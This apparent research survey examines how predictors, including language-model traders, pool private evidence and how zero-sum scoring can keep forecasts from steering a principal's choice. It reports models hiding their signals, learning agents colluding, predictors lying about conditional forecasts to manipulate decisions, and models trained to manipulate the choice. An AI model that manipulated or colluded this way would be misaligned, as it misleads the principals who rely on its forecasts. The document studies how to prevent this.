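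If both sides pass the test over enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. Aaronson proved the same bound for ideal Bayesians. Longer conversations also improve accuracy more. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any existing model into one that passes the test, whoever it talks to.

The doctor and the model can also exchange only the treatment each ranks highest, without stating probabilities. Under a similar condition, they reach treatments that are nearly best by both their estimates, and the bound falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 instead of 1,000 if ε and δ are both 0.1.

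Agreement still does not guarantee that the two parties have pooled their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions under which agreement does guarantee this. It compares the final forecasts with the best rule, chosen in hindsight, from a class of rules that use both parties' evidence.

The calibration test becomes stricter. Among the days with a given pair of successive forecasts, the party that forecasts second must do at least as well as the best rule in a class of rules that use only its own evidence. The classes must also be such that whenever some joint rule beats a constant forecast, a rule based on one party's evidence alone beats it too, if only slightly. The matching coins fail this condition when the joint rules include one that recognises a match, because neither coin helps on its own.

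Linear rules, which add up a weighted contribution from each piece of evidence, do satisfy it. The collaboration protocol therefore performs about as well in the long run as the best linear rule on the combined evidence, even if an adversary chooses the cases. In the original drug example, the pooled forecast is itself linear, starting at 50% and moving up or down about 22 percentage points for each document. For the matching coins, the best linear rule always forecasts 50%, so the guarantee holds but ensures nothing better than ignoring the coins.

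Collina and colleagues prove that their approach requires the second condition, and they show that a conversation is sometimes necessary. Suppose A reads a gauge that shows the true value plus a random error, and B knows only the error. B's sealed forecast is the same every day, because B can't infer anything about the true value from the error alone. The principal therefore can't recover the true value from the two sealed forecasts. But once B hears A's forecast, B can work out the reading and subtract the error.

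These results also apply to ideal Bayesians with a correct shared prior, since they pass the tests automatically. If two of them agree, their forecast is on average at least as accurate as the best linear rule, whatever the prior. Frongillo and colleagues' result guarantees the full pooled forecast, but only when the signals are substitutes. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) takes a related approach without repeated conversation. Each agent learns once, fixes its model and passes its predictions through a network.

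All these protocols specify how the parties update and assume that they follow the instructions, but zero-sum scoring gives a predictor reasons not to. If the ministry scores only the final forecasts, A gains nothing from being accurate in earlier rounds and may lose by helping B. The theorems show that predictors can pool evidence without a common prior or unlimited computing power, but not that rivals would choose to.

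Sealed forecasts avoid this conflict, and calibration can help the principal combine them. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) studies a decision-maker who knows only that each forecaster is calibrated on its own. In the paper's example, applied here to 90 days, one expert puts the chance of rain at 1/3 for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. Another puts it at 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. If both are calibrated, it rains on 20 of the first 30 days but also on only 20 of the first 60. The middle 30 days must therefore be dry, which neither expert's forecasts reveal alone.

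Calibration usually narrows the possibilities without determining a single answer, so Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed result across the possibilities that remain. In the drug example, A and B each report 80% half the time and 20% the other half, and their reports match in 68% of cases. The ministry can deduce from these frequencies alone that when both say 80%, the regulator approves the drug between 88% and 100% of the time. The correct figure is 94.1%. If A and B had read the same document, their reports would always match, and the same calculation would give exactly 80%. The ministry can therefore learn a good deal about how much the evidence overlaps from a long record of honest sealed forecasts, even if it knows neither the predictors' priors nor what they read.

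## Do language-model traders pool what they privately know?

The agreement protocols above specify how predictors should learn from each other's forecasts. Galanis tested whether language models can do this unaided, by giving them private signals and letting them trade in a subsidised market. The markets mostly reached the right answer when traders had to infer little from each other, but mostly failed when they had to infer a lot.

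### Three traders and three facts

In every market in the experiment, three traders bet on whether a company's profits will exceed one million. The answer depends on three facts: whether sales exceed one million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each country's sales have a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The traders take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each has £1,000 and trades with an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule, so a price of 75 pence is a forecast of 75%.

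The prompt tells all the traders how likely each fact is, who knows which facts, and how the facts determine the answer, so they have a common prior. It also lists how far various trades would move the price, so the models don't have to calculate this themselves.

There are four versions. The last column shows the price after each trader's first turn if they all trade honestly and draw every correct inference.

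| Version | Each trader knows | The answer is yes if | Facts that are true | Correct answer | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | A, B, C | Yes | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | A, B | No | 25%, 50%, 0% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | A, B, C | Yes | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | A, B, C | No | 50%, 50%, 0% |

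In the easy version, trader 1 knows that A is true. The answer is then yes unless B and C are both false, so trader 1 moves the price to 75%. If A were false, trader 1 would move the price to 25%. Trader 2 can therefore infer from the price that A is true. It also knows that B is true, so it moves the price to 100%.

In the very hard version, trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. The solution takes three steps.

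1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are true. The answer is then yes if A is false and no if A is true, so trader 1 sets the price to 50%. If B and C were both false, trader 1 would know that the answer was no and would set the price to zero. Everyone can now rule that case out.
2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true and leaves the price at 50%. If C were false, trader 2 would know from step 1 that B was true. It would then know the answer, and would move the price to 100% if A was true or to zero if A was false. The unchanged price therefore tells everyone that C is true.
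3. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and has just learned that C is true. All three facts are true, so the answer is no, and trader 3 moves the price to zero.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about children who can see each other's dirty faces but not their own. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

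All four questions are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that rational traders will pool their information in every equilibrium. For the very hard version, suitable weights are −1 for a trader who sees two true facts, −10 for one who sees two false facts, and 4 for one who sees one of each. Their sum is positive when exactly two facts are true and negative otherwise.

### How often the price reached the answer

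In January 2026, Galanis formed 12 teams from eight models, ranging from the small open-weight gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The first wave had 1,772 markets. The median probability of the correct answer was 91% overall, close to 100% in the easy and medium versions, 73% in the hard version and 50% in the very hard version.

In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table shows how often the final price was within 10 percentage points of the correct answer and how often it was more than 90 points away.

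| Version | January: close | January: badly wrong | April: close | April: badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 5.8% | 80.6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 15.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 10.4% |

The perfect score in the medium version is weak evidence that the traders pool information, because trader 3 knows that C is false and can settle the question without learning anything from the others. In the very hard version, the April models were no better than the January models at finding the answer. They made fewer confident mistakes, but 66% of their markets ended near 50%, compared with 38% in January. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so these results may understate what current models can do.

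Within the January wave, more capable teams had smaller errors on average, mainly because they avoided disastrous forecasts. The median market hardly improved. A trader's profit rose by about £14 for each point its model scored on a general index of capability and fell by about £11 for each point in its group's average score.

Public comments, longer markets and an instruction to plan for later rounds had no detectable effect on accuracy. The test of comments could detect a change in average error of 7% of a standard deviation. The test of planning was much weaker in the hard version, where it could have missed an effect even if planning had eliminated the error in the typical market. The opening price affected accuracy only in the very hard version, where the worst markets ended further from the truth when they started closer to it.

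A second wave of 1,728 markets gave the same models a summary of the first wave's findings. It did not make them more accurate.

### Did traders hide information or fail to read it?

Each trader wrote a private note for its own later use and, in half of the markets, a public comment. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40. A difference in length is weak evidence of secrecy, so Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders concealed more in the harder versions and after reading in the summary of earlier results that comments did not affect accuracy.

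The traders did not plan their disclosures backwards from their own last turns. A trader on its last turn loses nothing by revealing its signal, but traders 1 and 2 were hardly more open then than at the start. Disclosure rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Trader 3 always acts in those rounds, so the cause could be its position rather than the round number. Either way, disclosure rose in round 6 of nine-round markets, although trader 3 would trade again in round 9.

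Strategic hiding cannot explain most of the pricing failures, because they were at least as common when traders had no reason to hide what they knew. In a three-round market, each trader has only one turn, so it cannot profit later from a rival's mistake. Yet the correct answer had almost no probability in 23.4% of the very hard three-round markets in January, compared with 22.9% of the nine-round ones. In the hard version, the shares were 25.7% for three rounds and 18.1% for nine.

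The traders' silence still mattered because an honest comment could have made up for poor inference. In the very hard version, trader 3 would have known the answer if trader 1 had written that B and C were true.

A published transcript shows a third way to lose information. In an easy market that opened at 50%, trader 1 correctly put the chance of yes at 75%. It should have bought 110 shares, for an expected gain of about £13, but it bought 534. This pushed the price above 99%, which trader 1 wrote was still below its own belief. At its own 75% estimate, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65. The other two traders then bought 500 shares each at almost £1. The final price was correct, but trader 1 would have pushed it there even if B and C had both been false.

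Such overshooting does little harm in the easy version, where the direction of trader 1's first trade is enough to reveal its signal. In the hard version, trader 1 should push the price down to 25% if A is true and to zero if A is false. Only the size of the trade reveals the signal, so a trader who sells too much in effect reports that A is false. In the very hard version, the most informative move is to leave the price unchanged.

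Galanis attributes the decline across versions to the depth of reasoning required, and compares it with laboratory studies in which most people manage no more than two steps. The harder versions also require more precise trading, and the experiment does not fully separate this effect from that of reasoning depth. For the April models, failed inference is the more likely explanation in the very hard version, because honest trades by the first two traders leave the price at 50%, and most of those markets ended there.

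### Teams with nothing to gain from secrecy

Language models can also fail to pool information when they have no reason to compete. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) asked groups of agents, usually four, to make a shared decision, such as where to evacuate a town. Every agent received the same basic facts, which favoured a wrong option, and some facts that the others lacked. Nobody told the agents that their information differed.

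Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. To find the cause, the researchers made each agent disclose everything in its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but had not shared them in the original discussions.

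Requiring agents to follow a fixed procedure for sharing information improved accuracy more than asking them to share it. On three tasks, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47%. On the 18 tasks, its accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80% under a procedure that required each agent to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

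*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting team whose members must disclose their evidence. The members are copies of one model. They all receive the same half of the available documents and divide the rest among themselves. Each copy must cite the documents behind its argument, and all the copies receive the cited documents in the next round. They never see each other's probabilities. The system averages their final forecasts and pulls the result towards 30%, because the models tend to overestimate the chance that the answer is yes.

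On 250 Polymarket questions, the team's Brier score was 13.2% better than the strongest alternative's, but the researchers had set the final correction using those same questions. In a cleaner test on 231 questions from another benchmark, the improvement was 17.6%. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy received the same documents.

These forecasters were working together. But under zero-sum scoring, a predictor that cites its best document helps its rivals, so the ministry could not rely on predictors to volunteer citations. It could instead ask each one for its evidence separately, without showing the answers to the others.

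### Do newer models follow their own incentives?

The theory of zero-sum scoring assumes that a predictor maximises its score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested a similar assumption by letting an agent either keep a reward or pay to learn a fact that would help only another agent. The experiment varied the price of the fact and the agent's share of the team's reward, and each model made 3,015 decisions.

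GPT-5.6 Sol paid whenever doing so would leave it slightly better off, and never when it would leave it slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent safe.

Those decisions involved scripted partners. When Fable 5 played the full game with another copy of itself, it almost stopped paying at a moderate price. So a principal cannot assume that a model will pursue the score its prompt describes, or that its behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. Training a model on the score might produce different behaviour from describing the score in a prompt.

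Newer models can also exploit what they know about a rival. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The agents were told either the exact values of the buyers and costs of the sellers or only how these ranked. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only the rankings, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With the exact figures, the agents demanded better terms, and profitable trades fell through.

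The private information in these auctions was about what goods were worth to each agent, not about an uncertain event. The researchers also revealed it directly, so the results do not show whether these models could have inferred it from a rival's trades.

### What a subsidised market can show about zero-sum scoring

Galanis's market maker pays for every improvement in the forecast, so the no-trade theorem gives the traders no reason to refuse to trade. Their failures to pool information are therefore not evidence for the theorem, and success would not have shown that they would bet against each other without a subsidy.

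Correct play would have earned the traders £25 each on average from the subsidy, but they lost £46 each. They traded about 1,860 shares per market, when correct play would have produced about 1,115. Traders this eager might well accept zero-sum bets too, because refusing such a bet can require the same kind of inference that they struggled with. Confirming this would take an experiment without the subsidy.

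*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) comes closer to that setting. Ten GPT-5.2 traders, each with a private signal, trade through an order book. In pilot runs, traders prompted to be risk-averse rarely entered the market, and the researchers removed them from the experiment. These traders could put their money elsewhere, so their reluctance to enter does not show that they suspected better-informed rivals.

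How a sponsor spends its subsidy also matters. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which a sponsor pays a monitor to supply evidence. Paying for each report instead of each new piece of evidence encouraged repetition and raised the number of contracts settled wrongly from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. A market scoring rule avoids this problem because repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

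Sealed zero-sum scoring would spare the models both the inference from rivals' trades and the choice of how many shares to buy. Trader 1 in the transcript traded badly but had calculated its own probability correctly, and a sealed forecast would have needed only that number. The ministry would then have to do the inference itself. With honest sealed forecasts in Galanis's four versions, it would get these results:

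| Version | Sealed forecasts | Average | Best inference from the three forecasts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| Medium | 25%, 25%, 0% | 17% | 0% | No |
| Hard | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| Very hard | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 75% | No |

In the hard version, a trader whose fact was false would report zero, so three reports of 25% prove that all three facts are true. Their average is still 25%, which wrongly suggests that the event is unlikely.

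In the very hard version, even the best inference favors the wrong answer. Three reports of 50% rule out only the cases with fewer than two true facts. Four equally likely cases remain, and the answer is yes in three of them.

Publishing the forecasts and asking again would solve the problem if the traders stayed honest. If one fact were false, the two traders who could see it would report 100% in the second round, so three more reports of 50% would show that all the facts were true. But a second round can give traders a reason to mislead each other in the first. The ministry could avoid that by also collecting and scoring sealed forecasts about A, B and C.

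### Traders that learn to collude

Learning algorithms can settle into collusion without exchanging messages. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou and colleagues (2025) on informed speculators trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error. The speculators learned to react too weakly to their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), the traders in the 2024 version of the study had unequal information and the market makers set prices by a fixed rule.

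In Kyle's single auction, if two insiders each placed half the order that a single insider would place, they would earn 250 each instead of about 236, and would reveal half of the variance instead of two thirds. Either one could gain in the short run by trading more, so the arrangement lasts only if something keeps them from doing so.

Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. The first is the threat of punishment, where traders learn that if they trade aggressively now, others will trade aggressively later. This mechanism arises only when prices are not too efficient and the information gap is not too large. The second is a learning bias that the algorithms share, which can persist even in efficient markets.

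Punishment also appears among algorithms that set product prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that these algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they learned punishments that made it unprofitable to deviate for one period.

However, high prices alone do not prove collusion among language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that prices in its auctions did not fully converge to the competitive price under any condition tested. A price above that level may therefore reflect poor trading rather than collusion.

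Collusion threatens zero-sum scoring less directly than it threatens a financial market. Colluding insiders in a financial market take their extra profit from noise traders, but two predictors scored only against each other have no one else to take it from. If both withhold their signals, each scores zero, and either could do better by reporting honestly. In a subsidised market, a cartel of all the traders would earn the most by making the final forecast as accurate as possible.

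The danger is greater when there are other predictors to exploit, as in the earlier examples of a false consensus. Predictors can punish a defector only if they interact repeatedly and can notice the defection, so the ministry could make collusion harder by keeping individual forecasts and scores private. None of this helps if the predictors share a goal that matters more to them than their scores.

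Shared learning biases are harder to rule out, since they do not depend on a plan to raise joint profits. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studied groups of ten language-model traders, mainly copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The traders in a group were all right or all wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. If ten copies start from 50% and all report 60% because of one shared mistake, a ministry that combines their reports as independent evidence will arrive at 98%.

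## What goes wrong when the forecasts decide which action is taken?

If forecasts are sealed and compulsory, honesty is a predictor's best strategy only if its forecast cannot affect the outcome. But safety researchers proposed zero-sum scoring for principals that act on the forecasts. A predictor can then influence what the principal does, and private information can give it a reason to do so by forecasting dishonestly.

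### Why a single predictor steers the choice

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if the principal takes a particular action. Suppose the health ministry can fight an outbreak with plan 1 or plan 2, and it asks a predictor how likely each plan is to end the outbreak by spring. The predictor knows the chances are 50% for plan 1 and 20% for plan 2. The ministry adopts the plan with the higher forecast and later applies the logarithmic score to that forecast. It cannot score the other forecast, because nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have done.

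If the predictor is honest, the ministry adopts plan 1 and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the predictor reports 10% for plan 1 and an honest 20% for plan 2, the ministry adopts plan 2, and the expected score is

0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.500.

The lie gains the predictor 0.193 points, and the ministry cannot detect the lie because it never tries plan 1. The chance of ending the outbreak falls from 50% to 20%.

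Othman and Sandholm (2010) gave a similar example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem for a single predictor if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards a correct forecast of failure as much as a correct forecast of success. With two outcomes, an honest predictor expects its lowest score from a plan with a 50% chance of success, so it prefers almost any other plan. An asymmetric rule could favour successes, but the ministry would have to write its preferences over all possible outcomes into the formula. Hudson points out that specifying these preferences is a famously hard part of AI alignment.

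*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) treats the result as an unresolved problem for decision markets, which are sets of conditional prediction markets used to guide a choice. A trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a bad one.

The same thing happens in Hudson's intensive care example. A single predictor scores best by reporting the true 90% risk of death without extra care and a falsely higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, which lowers the predictor's expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.09.

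### How a rival with the same beliefs removes the incentive

In Hudson's main theorem, there is a second predictor that also knows the true chances. The ministry gives each predictor a zero-sum score for its forecast of the adopted plan. It also follows an optimistic rule, judging each plan by the more favourable of the two forecasts and adopting the plan that looks best. In every equilibrium, the ministry adopts the plan it would choose if it knew the truth, and both predictors forecast honestly for that plan.

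The proof rules out each kind of lie in turn.

1. A predictor that tells the truth about every plan cannot expect a negative score, since no forecast does better than the truth on whichever plan the ministry adopts. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium both predictors expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose both predictors claim that plan 2 has a 60% chance, and the ministry adopts it. Either one could switch to the true 20%. The ministry would still adopt plan 2 because of the other's 60%, and the honest predictor would expect to gain 0.335 points. This contradicts step 1.
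3. Suppose both claim that plan 1 has a 10% chance and are honest about plan 2, so the ministry adopts plan 2. Either one could switch to the true 50% for plan 1. The ministry would then adopt plan 1, and the honest predictor would expect to gain 0.511 points, which again contradicts step 1.

Predictors have less incentive to be honest about the rejected plan. If one predictor reports 1% for plan 2, its rival can report 51%, get plan 2 adopted and expect to gain 0.22 points. This threat rules out extreme lies, but any report from about 4% to just under 50% can occur in equilibrium. Under the Brier score, even a report of 0% can occur.

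The ministry may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast when the predictors disagree. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, provided the ministry's preferences meet a standard condition, which holds for anyone who maximises expected utility.

With three or more predictors, averaging the forecasts can lead the ministry to adopt the worse plan. Suppose the true chances are 60% for plan 1 and 55% for plan 2, but all three predictors report 2% and 55%. The ministry then adopts plan 2. No predictor can change the choice alone, because even if one switched to 100% and 0%, the averages would be about 35% for plan 1 and 37% for plan 2. Hudson shows that the ministry can prevent this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen predictor out of the average.

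Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can give these results. The ministry can still add a flat fee, or any payment that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer would have to build them in.

The plans also need to be specific. If the ministry asks only about "vaccination", a predictor's forecast could influence which vaccine the ministry buys. A detailed list could contain thousands of options, but the ministry can split it in half, ask for forecasts on each half, keep the better half and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options, and Hudson proves that this method preserves the incentives.

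### When the rival knows less

Now suppose only A knows that the chances are 50% and 20%. B knows nothing and reports 50% for both plans. The ministry averages the two forecasts for each plan and uses the logarithmic score.

| A's reports for plans 1 and 2 | Average forecasts | Plan adopted | A's expected zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% (honest) | 50% and 35% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% and 20% | 30% and 35% | 2 | +0.193 |

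A's honest report earns nothing, because B's guess happens to be right for plan 1. If A understates plan 1's chances, the ministry adopts the plan that B is wrong about. A gains as much from this as a single predictor would, because an uninformed rival that reports 50% subtracts the same amount from A's score whichever plan the ministry adopts.

Under the Brier score, A expects an honest forecast for the adopted plan to beat B's by the square of the gap between B's forecast and A's belief. A therefore expects to gain most if the ministry adopts the plan B is most wrong about, which need not be the most predictable one. If B reported 90% for a plan with a true chance of 50%, A would expect to gain 0.16 points from that plan, although its outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss.

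The optimistic rule blocks A's lie about plan 1, because B's forecast of 50% would still count. But it makes the ministry vulnerable to B's errors. If B reports 50% for plan 1 and 60% for plan 2, the ministry adopts plan 2 even if A is honest, and A expects to gain 0.335 points. A could get plan 1 adopted only by exaggerating that plan's chances, which would lower A's score. In Hudson's theorem, a rival that knows the truth corrects such errors before they affect the choice.

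In Hudson's toy experiments, the predictors disagreed somewhat. The simulated principal chose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes, and training rewarded models for any gain from influencing the choice. Models trained without a rival became more accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate about all actions together, and the principal's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

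In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training with dropout, which made the two forecasts differ slightly, reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suspects that these differences helped because they gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action taken. The same incentive leads A to promote plan 2. It did no harm in the experiment, perhaps because dropout varies at random, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage it could learn to exploit.

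### Paying for accuracy gives predictors a stake in the choice

A subsidy makes informed predictors willing to take part, but it can reward misreporting, just as an uninformed rival can. Suppose the ministry starts a market scoring rule with a forecast of 50% for each plan and rewards A for improving the forecast for whichever plan it adopts. A again earns nothing by reporting honestly, but earns 0.193 points by understating its forecast for plan 1.

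Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives the first developer a 60% chance and the second an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast for that developer was already 80%. If the expert instead pushes the second developer's forecast below 70%, the manager hires the first, and the expert profits from having raised the first developer's forecast from 60% to 70%.

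A subsidy can reward dishonesty even when two predictors have the same beliefs. Suppose A and B both know that the chances are 25% for plan 1 and 20% for plan 2. The ministry adds a noise predictor that always reports 50%, and ignores its forecasts when choosing a plan. If A and B are honest, the ministry adopts plan 1, and each expects to gain 0.065 points from the noise predictor. If both report 19% for plan 1, the ministry adopts plan 2, and each expects to gain 0.096 points.

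This lie is stable even under the optimistic rule, because if A switched to an honest 25% for plan 1, the ministry would adopt plan 1 and A's expected gain would fall to 0.071. Without the noise predictor, the same switch would raise A's expected score from zero to 0.011, so the lie would not be stable.

If the ministry pays predictors for improving on a fixed forecast, it rewards them for gathering evidence but also gives them a stake in which plan it adopts. A flat fee avoids creating that stake and can persuade weaker predictors to take part, but a predictor receives the same fee whether or not it has gathered any evidence.

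The ministry could also subsidise only questions whose answers no plan can affect, such as what a trial report contains. No predictor would then have a stake in which plan is chosen, but the ministry would have to work out for itself what the answers imply about each plan.

### Forecasts that assume the action will be taken

Private information causes a second problem because the ministry scores a forecast only if it takes the action. A predictor therefore does best to report what it would believe if it knew the ministry had chosen the action, and that choice reveals something about the rivals' forecasts.

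Suppose the ministry will roll out a vaccine only if the average of two sealed forecasts of its success is at least 70%. If the ministry doesn't roll it out, both predictors score zero. The predictors have the same prior and the same kind of documents as in the drug example. B reports its honest forecast, which is either 80% or 20%.

If A's document is encouraging, the roll-out goes ahead only if B's is too. The pooled forecast is then 94.1%, so A should report 94.1% instead of 80%. This raises A's Brier margin over B from zero to 0.020 points whenever the roll-out goes ahead. If both predictors reasoned this way and the ministry combined their reports as independent evidence, it would get 99.6%.

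If A's document is discouraging, A has a reason to hide it. An honest report of 20% stops the roll-out, and A scores zero. If A reports 60% instead, the roll-out goes ahead whenever B reports 80%. The two documents then cancel out, so the true chance of success is 50%. A's expected penalty is 0.26 and B's is 0.34, so A expects to gain 0.08 points. The ministry sees an average forecast of 70% and rolls out a vaccine with a 50% chance of success.

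Zero-sum scoring therefore suppresses private evidence in this case, even though the forecasts are sealed and neither predictor can refuse to answer. The cause is A's influence over the decision, not a reluctance to bet. B has similar incentives, so it would not stay honest either.

The blog post *Decision Selection Bias* explains that a decision market estimates what will happen given that the principal chooses an action, but the principal needs to know what the action would cause. For example, if a board fires its chief executive only after discovering hidden trouble, the share price may be low after a firing even if the firing helped. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that this makes conditional markets unsuitable for futarchy, a proposal to let such markets choose policies.

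*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* replies that the bias comes from new information that arrives after the prices form but before the decision. It suggests running a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. This solution does not help with sealed forecasts, because the new information that affects the decision is the rivals' forecasts. Predictors would have to see each other's forecasts and then forecast again.

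### Could repeated forecasts solve the problem?

Hudson looked for a combination of scoring rule and decision rule that would get predictors with private signals to report honestly in a single round, but came to doubt that one exists. Hudson then conjectured that if predictors share a common prior, some combination of rules might make their repeated public forecasts converge to the pooled forecast.

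Aumann's agreement theorem makes the idea plausible, but it does not cover predictors that lie to gain an advantage. Hudson mainly worries that a predictor might mislead its rivals in early rounds and profit from their mistakes later. The conjecture also has to exclude questions like the matching coins, where even honest forecasts never pool the evidence.

The closest proven result is Ostrovsky's theorem that traders eventually reveal the value of a separable security. But the traders in his model bet on something their forecasts cannot change, and a subsidy pays them to correct errors. In a decision market, the same subsidy could give traders a reason to influence which action is chosen. Hudson suspects that any solution will be a proof that ordinary zero-sum training is enough, but also sees a fair chance that no solution exists.

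### Scoring copies of one model

The simplest way to give predictors equal beliefs is to run two copies of one model on the same inputs. If the ministry has both documents, it can show both to each copy. This doesn't help if the evidence is stored in the weights of models that rival companies refuse to share.

Whether copies have a reason to be honest also depends on how they reason about each other. If a copy expects its twin to give the same answer, whatever that answer is, it expects every report to score zero and has no reason to be honest. Hudson's argument works if each copy follows causal decision theory, meaning that it considers only what its own report causes and treats its twin's report as fixed. Ensuring that a model reasons this way, and keeps doing so, is an unsolved problem.

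The ministry could also use copies when the evidence has to stay separate. Two copies could read the trial report and compete only with each other, while another two did the same with the inspection record. Neither copy in a pair would know more than its rival, so neither could gain by steering the ministry towards the rival's mistakes. But the ministry would still score forecasts only for the action it took, and the roll-out in the vaccine example would depend on the other pair. Two copies with an encouraging document would therefore still report 94.1%.

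Recent work still relies on predictors having equal information. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies which details a forecast should include. In its example, a company chooses between its old software and an update. The company values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. With a full forecast, the old software has an expected value of 7.60 and the update 7.45. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company splits their total probability evenly, the values become 7.10 and 7.83, so the company wrongly chooses the update. Combining the two kinds of success does not lead to the wrong choice.

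The proposed remedy is to add a second predictor. The first predictor proposes a simplified list of outcomes, and the second may add detail. The scoring rewards simplicity, but the first predictor loses a larger number of points to the second if the added detail changes the decision. In equilibrium, the first predictor gives the simplest list that leads to a decision no further detail would change.

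In one experiment, a model learned to reveal about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and a judge still identified more than 98.5% of the digits. In another, Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. Prompts that described the scoring scheme led to more accurate decisions with fewer tests than ordinary prompts did.

The same model played every expert in these experiments, so all the experts had the same information. This matters because the scheme rewards a predictor for changing the decision, not for improving it. If the second predictor had private evidence, the first could not foresee which details might overturn the decision. The second might then earn the reward by revealing a misleading part of what it knew.

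### Separating advice from forecasting

Caspar Oesterheld has suggested giving the two tasks to different predictors. One, the adviser, recommends a plan. The ministry follows it and rewards the adviser in proportion to how good the outcome is. The other, the forecaster, predicts that plan's outcome and receives an ordinary proper score.

If the ministry gives the adviser one point if the outbreak ends, the adviser expects 0.5 points from plan 1 and 0.2 from plan 2, so it recommends plan 1. The forecaster cannot change the plan, so it does best by reporting its true belief. The two predictors don't need the same information.

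In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a principal can reward a single expert for revealing the best action and its expected value, but not for revealing anything more about the possible outcomes without weakening the incentive to give good advice. To learn the expected value, the principal can sell the expert shares in the project at rising prices. The expert buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth. With several experts, the principal must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who did would profit from bad advice.

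Hudson objects that this approach requires the principal to specify how much it values each outcome, and that an outcome could change those values or the principal's ability to report them. Oesterheld replies that the principal has to rate only the outcome that occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, the principal has to compare probability distributions over all possible outcomes, which may be harder. Hudson's objection matters little if the ministry can count infections, but it matters more if the ministry pays according to its general satisfaction, because a powerful adviser could gain by manipulating that judgment.

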